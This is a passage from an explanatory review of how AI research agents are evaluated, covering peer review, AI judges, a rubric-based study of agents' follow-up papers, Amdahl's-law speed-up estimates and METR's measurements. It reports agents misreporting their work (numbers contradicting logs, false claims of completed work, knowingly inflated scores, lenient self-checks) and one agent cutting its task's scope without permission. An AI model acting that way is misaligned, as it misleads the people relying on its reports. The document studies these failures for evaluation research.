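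Choosing good candidates in advance matters much more when checks are slow. If an agent could raise the share of working candidates from one in 1,000 to one in 50, a single plate of 96 would have an 86% chance of containing at least one that works. The search would then probably take two weeks instead of 21. With one-second checks, the same improvement would save about 16 minutes. An agent in biology therefore needs to predict which ideas will work. Neither a language model nor human experts did this well in the Stanford experiments.

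### Why agent benchmarks exclude the laboratory

A benchmark that gives an agent a virtual computer and a few hours to work rules out physical experiments, even if its topics come from the natural sciences. Agents in EurekaBench usually work in a simulator, TruthInsightBench supplies finished datasets, and the fruit fly pipeline starts from videos that scientists had already recorded.

Designers have good reasons for this. Repeating a laboratory task for every new model would cost far more than running a program again, and two agents could get different results because one had a bad batch of cells. But the scores provide little evidence of how an agent would cope with such problems. An agent analyzing a finished dataset can try 20 analyses in an hour. If it could run only one plate every two weeks, it would have to decide which controls to include before seeing any results, and forgetting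 one would add another two weeks.

A simulator avoids the delay, but it can only show what follows from the assumptions built into it. If a simulated cell lacks a reaction, no experiment on it can reveal that reaction's effects. Simulations are most useful for deciding what to test in the laboratory, and someone still has to do those tests.

### A drug candidate for an eye disease

Researchers can study agents in laboratory science by having the agents do the thinking while people do the physical work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robin*, a paper named after the system they built at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory. They asked the system to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

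Robin searched the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away debris. It suggested drugs to try and a way to measure their effect in cultured cells. The researchers ran the experiments, and Robin analyzed the data. A compound that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase did well in the first round, so Robin proposed more candidates. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors already use for glaucoma, another eye disease. Robin also proposed an experiment to find out how ripasudil worked, and its analysis of the results pointed to a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

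The division of work differed from that in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Stage | Riemann hypothesis | Ripasudil |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Riemann | The FutureHouse team |
| Defining success | Mathlib's contributors | Robin, by choosing what to measure in cells |
| Finding an approach | Alpöge and Claude | Robin |
| Carrying out the work | Claude, with Alpöge's guidance | The FutureHouse team, in the laboratory |
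| Interpreting the result | Mostly still to do | Robin and the FutureHouse team |
| Final check | Proof checkers, within about a day | Trials in patients, still to do at publication |

Robin covered more of the intellectual stages of research than most benchmarks test, using models that are now well behind the best. It also changed its candidate drugs in response to real measurements, which few benchmarks require. But this was one project, so it can't show how often such a system would succeed. Ghareeb and colleagues didn't have experts choose drugs for the same cells under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether Robin chose better than a specialist would have. They reported that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease, though Gupta and Pruthi's results are a reason for caution about such claims.

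The laboratory result confirmed that ripasudil makes cultured cells engulf more debris, but not that the drug preserves patients' sight. Many drugs that work in cells fail in people, because they don't reach the right tissue, have harmful effects or act on a process that matters less in the disease than researchers thought. Since the disease usually progresses slowly, a trial would have to follow patients for months or years, however much Robin's reasoning improved.

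## Judging research that has no reference answer

When an agent works on a question that nobody has answered, graders have no reference answer to compare its work with. A proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true, and a trial in patients can eventually show whether a drug works. For most other research, graders have to judge the work itself, including whether the agent did what its paper describes. Evaluators have tried conference referees, language models and rubrics written by scientists, but all of them can miss serious problems.

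### Blind peer review

Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 and Intology's Zochi are the AI systems best known for getting papers past referees. AI Scientist-v2 got one of its three workshop papers past the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings. The main proceedings have a higher standard than a workshop, but Kirgis and colleagues note that people were involved in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and answering the referees.

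One success in three attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Sakana AI disclosed its two failures, but a developer that announced only successes could submit 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, and have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. People could also pick the most promising of several hundred generated papers before submitting any, in which case even a complete list of submissions would omit most of the failures.

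Referees' decisions are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. The second figure is higher because conferences reject most submissions, so the disagreements are a larger share of the accepted papers than of all papers. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 24, each accepts 12 papers that the other rejects, and both accept only 13.

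This noise helps anyone who submits many weak papers, since a few will be accepted by chance. Referees also have little chance of catching invented results. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line, and they may have only a few hours for each paper. They can usually trust the experiments that human authors report, because inventing data would put those authors' careers at risk, but this reason for trust doesn't apply to an agent.

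### AI reviewers

Language models can review papers much more cheaply than people can. MLR-Bench uses them to grade agents' papers, but Lee and colleagues report that its developers also found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of their coding-agent tasks. Those agents were from 2025, and the rate may be lower for current ones.

A judge that reads only the paper misses invented results because they look just like measured ones. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported 400 epochs of training (passes through the data) in its paper. The logs showed 320, but nothing in the text would make a reader suspect the discrepancy.

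Some statistical checks need only the paper. The GRIM test, for example, looks for averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. If ten people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.1, so a reported average of 3.47 reveals an error. But if an agent invented a possible average, such as 3.5, the test would not catch it.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own. Reviews that also used the agents' files found further failures, but outsiders often can't do this kind of review. Although most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with code, only 38% included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

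Access to the files doesn't solve the problem completely either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 numbers from agents' papers, each with the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files. The model accepted as supported 95% of the numbers that the files supported, but also 19 of the 53 that human annotators had judged unsupported, often because the same value appeared in the files as the result of a different experiment.

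### Grading against scientists' own conditions

*Into the Unknown*, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, gives the AI judge the agent's files and a detailed standard to apply. Ten scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

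About half of the studies are exploratory and have no single metric to improve. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails, and must decide which experiments would answer that.

Each agent gets the original paper with its code and data, the new direction, and all the conditions the judge will apply. It can search the internet and has no time limit. Because agents often stopped too early in trial runs, the harness relaunches them for up to five rounds and has them check whether their work is complete.

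GPT-6 Astra then grades each submission four times, and a rubric item counts as met if at least three of the four verdicts agree that it is. The items belong to three conditions:

- **Integrity.** The paper describes work that the agent actually did, and its numbers trace to the logs.
- **Completeness.** The submission includes the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

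Nine agents attempted all 15 studies, which took 1,943 hours in total. Strict grading requires a submission to meet every item. Lee and colleagues also report how many submissions met at least 90% of the items for each condition. The last three columns below show the strict count followed by the count at 90%, out of 15 submissions per agent.

| Model | Integrity items met | Other items met | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
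|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
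| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| All 135 submissions | | | 21 / 31 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 12 |

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims that the agent had completed some piece of work appeared in 68. Cruder cheating was rare, and only two submissions presented hard-coded values as computed results.

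Many of the other failures involved record-keeping. The required files were inadequate in 128 submissions, for example because the agent had not kept a timestamped plan or a training log for each repetition. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, so better record-keeping alone would not have made them pass.

Lee and colleagues searched 64 trajectories for three behaviors that might explain why agents fell short. Claude Opus 5 proposed examples, and three of the researchers checked each one.

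The most common behavior, in 58 trajectories, was lenient self-verification, where an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement. GLM-5.3, for instance, declared a paper finished after it passed 21 checks, including one on the PDF's page count. But the task required the paper to describe certain methods before the results, and the paper didn't.

Agents failed to backtrack in 34 trajectories. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to improve a model of the forces between atoms. Its method beat the baseline on one division of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had missed its main target but still wrote the paper.

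In 21 trajectories, an agent reduced the scope of its task without permission. For example, GLM-5.3 read that an image-processing experiment needed 64 filters. It had no deadline, but it used 16 filters and smaller images because it predicted that the runs could take 30 hours.

These counts may not apply to the best agents. None of the 64 trajectories came from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the only six without lenient self-verification all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest agent in the sample.

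### The effect of requiring every item

Strict grading made a score of zero out of 135 very likely, so the score does not necessarily mean total failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the judge graded 2,376 integrity items, about 17.6 per submission. Counting all three conditions, it graded 10,638 items, about 78.8 per submission.

Small failure rates compound across items, as they do across the stages of a project. GPT-6 Astra met 97.77% of the integrity items, of which there were 17.6 on average. If the items were independent, it would pass the whole integrity check with probability 0.9777^17.6, or about 67%. That would be ten of its 15 submissions, and 11 passed. It met 83.6% of the other items, which averaged 61.2, so the same calculation gives it a probability of about 0.002% of meeting all of them.

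Much better agents would also have failed most of the time. One that met 95% of the items would submit a perfect paper in about 2% of attempts, and one that met 99% would do so in 45%. The strict result therefore can't distinguish agents that are nearly good enough from very weak ones.

In practice, failures cluster in certain papers. From GPT-5.6 Sol's average, we would expect about two passes on integrity, but it got six. Perfect submissions are therefore somewhat more likely than these figures suggest, though probably not by enough to make a count of zero surprising.

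Strict grading is easier to defend for integrity than for the other conditions. Under strict grading, a submission can fail for one false claim about a central experiment or for badly ordered sections. The false claim can make the paper worthless, but an editor could easily correct the order.

Twelve of the 135 submissions reached 90% of the scientist's standard, and most of the nine agents produced none of them. A submission with 17 or 18 integrity items can fail one, even the most important, and still reach 90%. The agents that never reached 90% therefore typically failed at least two integrity items in every paper. So most submissions fell well short even when perfection wasn't required.

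Comparing all these scores with human scores would help to interpret them, but nobody has yet done the follow-up studies. Good researchers graded on the same rubric might also fail many of the record-keeping items.

### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and gave them 11 of the 21 passes on integrity. This is reason to suspect bias, because earlier research found that language models can recognize and prefer their own writing. Lee and colleagues chose Astra because it was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, though consistency doesn't rule out bias. In a test on 52 submissions, Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Opus 5.5.

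Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with the original papers' authors, who read anonymous follow-ups by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goals. The rubrics covered 75% of their criticisms about scientific quality, and the judge agreed with 64% of the covered ones.

One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without showing how that work motivated the new method, though the judge had given the paper high marks for engaging with the literature. A judge using a rubric can check that a comparison is present more easily than assess whether it supports the argument.

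This test can't show whether Astra favored its own work, because none of the papers were Astra's. It also measured agreement with criticisms, so a judge that was much too harsh could have scored well.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide better evidence. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and rubrics. The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

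| Agents' developers | Submissions | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A competitor's model also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favoritism probably doesn't fully explain their lead. Opus 5.5 was especially lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but there were so few submissions that this could be chance.

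Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers in a paper to the agent's result files. It requires the value to match and the surrounding words to identify the right result. On average, it traced 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each other agent. The program misses most traceable numbers, so a low share doesn't mean the rest are false, and it covered only four of Astra's papers. But because it contains no language model, it can't be biased toward its own writing, which makes it useful independent support for the ranking.

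The number of passes is less certain. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, and Astra passed six. Nobody has had experts settle the disagreements, so it's unclear which judge was more accurate. The sample deliberately included many of the submissions that had passed, so its pass rates can't be extrapolated to all 135. Still, the count of 114 failures depends partly on the judge, and a different judge could have failed noticeably fewer.

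### Why the findings on honesty differ

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed the integrity check as not honest. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations also assessed how truthfully agents report their work and reached different conclusions.

| | *Into the Unknown* | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's goal | Meet a long list of stated conditions | Beat a strong baseline | Write a paper for a leading conference |
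| Evidence about honesty | AI judge with access to the agent's files | Transcripts and write-ups | Logs that the research team read |
| Main finding | 114 of 135 papers failed at least one integrity item | Both agents knowingly inflated their results | Main agents reported their work fairly honestly |

The choice of model can't explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both main papers in the shadow evaluations, but all 15 papers it submitted in *Into the Unknown* were inconsistent with their code, and nine falsely reported work as completed.

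Part of the explanation is that the studies counted different things as dishonest. A paper that claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine fails the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, even if the agent just miscounted. Kirgis and colleagues looked for signs that an agent had hidden or distorted experiments to support a better story, so they might not have counted such a small mismatch.

Owen found something closer to deception in InnovationEval, because the agents' transcripts showed that they knew their repeated runs would inflate the scores. But a number picked from repeated runs still comes from a real experiment and appears in the logs, so it can pass a check that covers only its source. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had separate items for selective reporting and marked only 5% of them as failed. The judge may have missed cases, or agents may have had less reason to select results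 when they weren't trying to maximize a single score.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that most of the false numbers in *Into the Unknown* come from careless reporting, not invention. Annotators checked 211 reported results and found 53 that the files didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared elsewhere in the files, attached to a different experiment, measure or run. In one case, a paper gave the standard deviation from another experiment as the error of its own method. The other six didn't appear in the files at all.

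This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. About the same share of the unsupported numbers appeared there (47 of 53). Some of the errors look like copying mistakes, but the totals alone can't rule out invention.

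The agents' instructions could also matter. InnovationEval's agents had a baseline to beat, which gave them a reason to repeat runs and keep the best. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had a long list of requirements and had to decide for themselves whether they had finished, which may have made them more likely to claim that they had met each one. The double-checking and outside reviews in the shadow evaluations probably prevented some false claims.

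The checks may also have differed in how many small errors they could catch. An AI judge can compare dozens of statements with the files and repeat the comparison three times. People reading the logs of a six-day project can more easily notice a misleading story than a wrong number of epochs. Kirgis and colleagues have released the logs for one of their two projects, so other researchers could grade that project's paper with an integrity rubric like the one in *Into the Unknown*. If the paper failed on many items, the apparent honesty in the shadow evaluations would be due largely to how people had checked.

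## How untested stages limit the overall speed-up

If an agent does part of a research project a hundred times faster than a person, the whole project speeds up by much less, because people still do the rest at their usual pace. The overall gain depends on how much of the work the agent can do and whether extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another, neither of which benchmarks measure.

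### Amdahl's law for a research project

Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend six weeks writing code and running experiments, and four choosing the question, designing the experiments and working out what the results mean. If an agent does the six-week part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.06 weeks and the whole project takes 4.06 weeks, which is only about 2.5 times as fast as before.

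More generally, let p be the share of the time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, and the overall speed-up is the inverse:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, an argument the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about the limits of running a program on many processors at once.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
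|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| p = 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| p = 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Benchmarks provide evidence about s, since evaluators can compare an agent's time with an expert's on the same task, but almost none about p, which depends on how long researchers spend on work that no benchmark covers. In the ten-week project, making the agent ten times faster again would save about two more working hours. An agent that could also do half of the remaining four weeks of work would nearly double the overall speed-up, to 4.8.

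Speeding up some stages can also add work to others. If researchers need an extra week to check what the agent did, the speed-up in the example falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

### Trading judgment for experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. But researchers who can run experiments almost for free may not have to think so hard about which ones to run. Economists model such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

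Y = (aE^r + (1 − a)J^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, E is execution (coding and running experiments), J is judgment (choosing experiments and interpreting them), and a is the weight on execution. Y, E and J all equal 1 before AI arrives. The number r, which is at most 1, measures how easily execution and judgment can replace each other.

Suppose a = 0.5, AI raises execution to 100, and judgment stays at 1. If r = −1, output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with a in place of p. If r = 0.5, output is (0.5 × √100 + 0.5)², or about 30.

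| | Output if E = 100 | Output if E = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r = −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| r close to 0 | 10 | 100 |
| r = 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 |

When r = −1, judgment is a bottleneck. A laboratory can run 100 times as many experiments, but it has no better idea which ones matter or what the results mean, so most of the extra experiments add little. The agents in the shadow evaluations were in roughly this position, because they ran plenty of experiments but chose them poorly.

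When r = 0.5, quick experiments can substitute for judgment. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 by about 11%. The agent didn't have to know in advance which changes would work, because each test took about five minutes and produced a clear score. Where a test takes weeks or gives an ambiguous result, r is probably much lower.

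The closest available estimate of r is for a different pair of inputs, computing power and researchers' labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted so strongly toward computing that the two inputs seem to replace each other easily, with an r of about 0.6.

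But the largest models have also grown, so an experiment at close to full scale needs more computing power than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, they found that labor could hardly replace experiments. If so, computing power would soon limit what even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could do.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. They consist of only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

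### Whether AI will remove the bottlenecks

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, doubt that faster progress on narrow tasks will make AI progress explosive. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point to limits on computing power and the need to collect data from the real world. They also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because they aren't slowing progress yet. For example, the importance of energy infrastructure wasn't clear until companies began to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. This example is a good reason to expect more unforeseen bottlenecks, but AI progress continued after the energy bottleneck appeared, so others may only cause delays.

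Forecasters of rapid self-improvement also expect bottlenecks at first. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that if AI made coding about 100 times faster, AI research as a whole would go only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to do next.

Even that estimate depends on substituting coding for computing power. If coding took half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of only about 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland get the rest from this substitution. They estimate that a team given all of a company's computing power instead of a fifth would currently work only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often be idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, it could work about five times faster. AI could also save computing power by checking experiments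 for bugs beforehand and stopping failed ones early.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to go about 25 times faster once AI does all the research labor, including choosing experiments. They estimate that if everyone worked 30 times faster with the same computers, progress would be only about seven times faster, because there would be less computing power for each hour of thought. The rest of the speed-up comes from having many more workers, all as good as the best human researcher. These figures rest partly on informal surveys of six and eight people. A different method gave a speed-up of 417 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high.

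Their best argument is that automating judgment is itself a research problem, so faster research will solve it sooner. They give a 15% chance that the first AI to surpass the best human coders will also surpass the best researchers. If it doesn't, they expect that people would need about four years to close the gap without AI's help. Their median estimate for the whole step with AI's help is about four months.

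However, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that correct answers to train on are hard to find for tasks such as managing a research team. Benchmark designers leave out such tasks for the same reason, so the untested stages may also be the hardest to train. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably recognized good research could provide the training signal, but it is unclear whether their own reviewer is reliable enough.

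The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the later speed-ups in the AI 2027 scenario, which reach 2,000-fold. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if at most one hour of a 2,000-hour working year still has to be done at human speed. The post argues that some of the work in cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing for safety will be hard to automate.

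The reply is that speed-ups of this size come only after AI has surpassed the best people at every part of the research, when no human stage remains. In the comments below the post, its author agreed that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the scenario's milestones. The remaining disagreement is about how long those milestones take to reach and whether computing power runs short. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a December 2025 update, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier forecast, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

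*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines how much the remaining human work would matter. Many economic models represent research effort as a single number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. These tasks limit research output however much computing power AI has, but the limit rises as AI takes over more of the other tasks.

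Research can speed up enormously even when there are real bottlenecks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can replace one another, the ceiling is roughly 10 times the original output if AI can do 60% of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Amdahl's law would allow only 2.5 and 10 times. Tadepalli's ceilings are higher because people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work.

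In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI both takes over new tasks and gets more work out of the same chips fast enough. That happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and chip efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. This suggests that tasks only humans can do may not be the main obstacle.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over tasks from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. This assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Choosing a research question may take a person an afternoon and still be harder for an agent than a week of coding. If so, the share of research that AI can do may be growing more slowly than Tadepalli estimates. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

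### How much open-ended research AI progress needs

AI may be able to keep improving without much of the research that agents are bad at. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI's algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are needed for AI to speed up its own development, so an AI that was excellent at optimizing code and training methods could do this while making slow progress on messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

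If AI speeds up only some parts of research, though, the acceleration could stall. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them uses by a factor of 100. The total falls by only about half, and any large further reduction has to come from the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

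The easy improvements may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If it can reach 60% of the apples, it will soon pick nearly all of them, and running it twice as long won't double the harvest. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, a human invention called Muon cut training time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. When METR had agents work on the same problem, the best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,000.

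Those agents ran on models no newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The mathematical results from late 2026 suggest that newer models can reach ideas that are much harder to find. Progress would then sustain itself if each generation found enough improvements to make the next step larger than the last. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback isn't yet that strong but is getting stronger. In a METR note (2026), two of them write that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

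Muon came from work on a problem with a simple metric, and developers have since used it to train some very large models, so optimizing a metric can lead to important advances. But Muon also took theoretical insight, which the agents' contributions to the competition lacked. METR points out that many parts of AI research don't consist of maximizing an existing metric. Even where a metric exists, checking whether a new pretraining method works at full scale may take millions of dollars of computing power. Improvements to post-training, or to how efficiently a finished model runs, are often much cheaper to check.

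Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they tested may not be necessary for automating AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect agents that work only on verifiable tasks to produce narrow gains, such as cheaper and faster models. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

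If AI progress depends mostly on measurable improvements, the missing stages matter less for AI than for other sciences. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose that agents could do 90% of the work at an AI company 100 times faster, but only 40% of the work in a biology laboratory. Research would then go about nine times faster at the company and about 1.7 times faster at the laboratory.

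## Measured acceleration and its use in safety decisions

Amdahl's law can predict how much AI speeds up research only if you know how much of the work AI can take over, and benchmarks don't measure that. Evaluators can also try to measure the speed-up directly by asking researchers how much faster they work, running trials with and without AI, comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money, or tracking how quickly new results arrive. All four methods can cover stages of research that benchmarks leave out, but their estimates for the same company range from less than 2x to about 12x.

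### What researchers report about themselves

A survey can cover a researcher's whole job, including dead ends and decisions about what to try next. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an average answer of about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

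People are poor judges of their own speed. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Even an accurate estimate would cover only a researcher's own work. Researchers may now set up an experiment in an afternoon but still wait days for a training run.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this conclusion on other evidence, such as its own evaluations.

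Four of 18 respondents thought a later model, Mythos Preview, could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. Even if those 18 people were a random sample, the true share who thought so could be from about 6% to 48%.

Records of what people produce don't depend on memory. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

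That conclusion depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose coding has a weight of one half in the production function from the previous section. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of about 2.8 (√8) if r is close to 0, but only 1.8 if r = −1.

### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time. In its early 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for. In a later comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, it randomly assigned people to one of the two models and found a 1.8-fold speed-up.

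Trials that require some work without AI have become harder to run because many developers no longer want to work without it. METR repeated its 2025 trial with newer tools and found that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

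To see how large this effect could be, suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, AI saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer leaves the tasks AI speeds up out of the trial because they might have to do them by hand, the trial will find no saving.

One alternative is to examine records of ordinary work. *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Deng, 2026) does this with 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff. Nobody has to work without AI, but someone still has to estimate how long each task would have taken without it.

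Trials are also short, so they can't easily show whether a researcher who writes code faster discovers more over a year.

### What agents and people achieve for the same money

A benchmark score usually doesn't include what the result cost. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that does, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

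METR estimated how much human work it takes to speed up training by studying a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, the same competition that produced Muon. Two prolific contributors described how long their improvements had taken. METR combined those interviews with a language model's estimates and calculated that cutting training time by 1% takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

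METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each for models and computing, and had them start from the competition's March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Because training times vary by chance, it retested their improvements many times, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of about $3,300 and $2,300.

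These estimates are very sensitive to the assumed cost of human progress.

| Cost for people to gain 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rest were tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as stopping the moment the model first reached the required score.

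METR concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed little to this competition. The experiment didn't measure what people can do with an agent's help, which is how most researchers use AI. The agents' harness was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But the models' developers may have trained them on this problem, which would make the agents look better than they would on a new one.

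### Anthropic's pace of progress

The pace of results reflects everything a company does, including choosing questions and giving up on bad ideas. METR looked at this pace when it assessed Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work between August and October, drawing on about 15 staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

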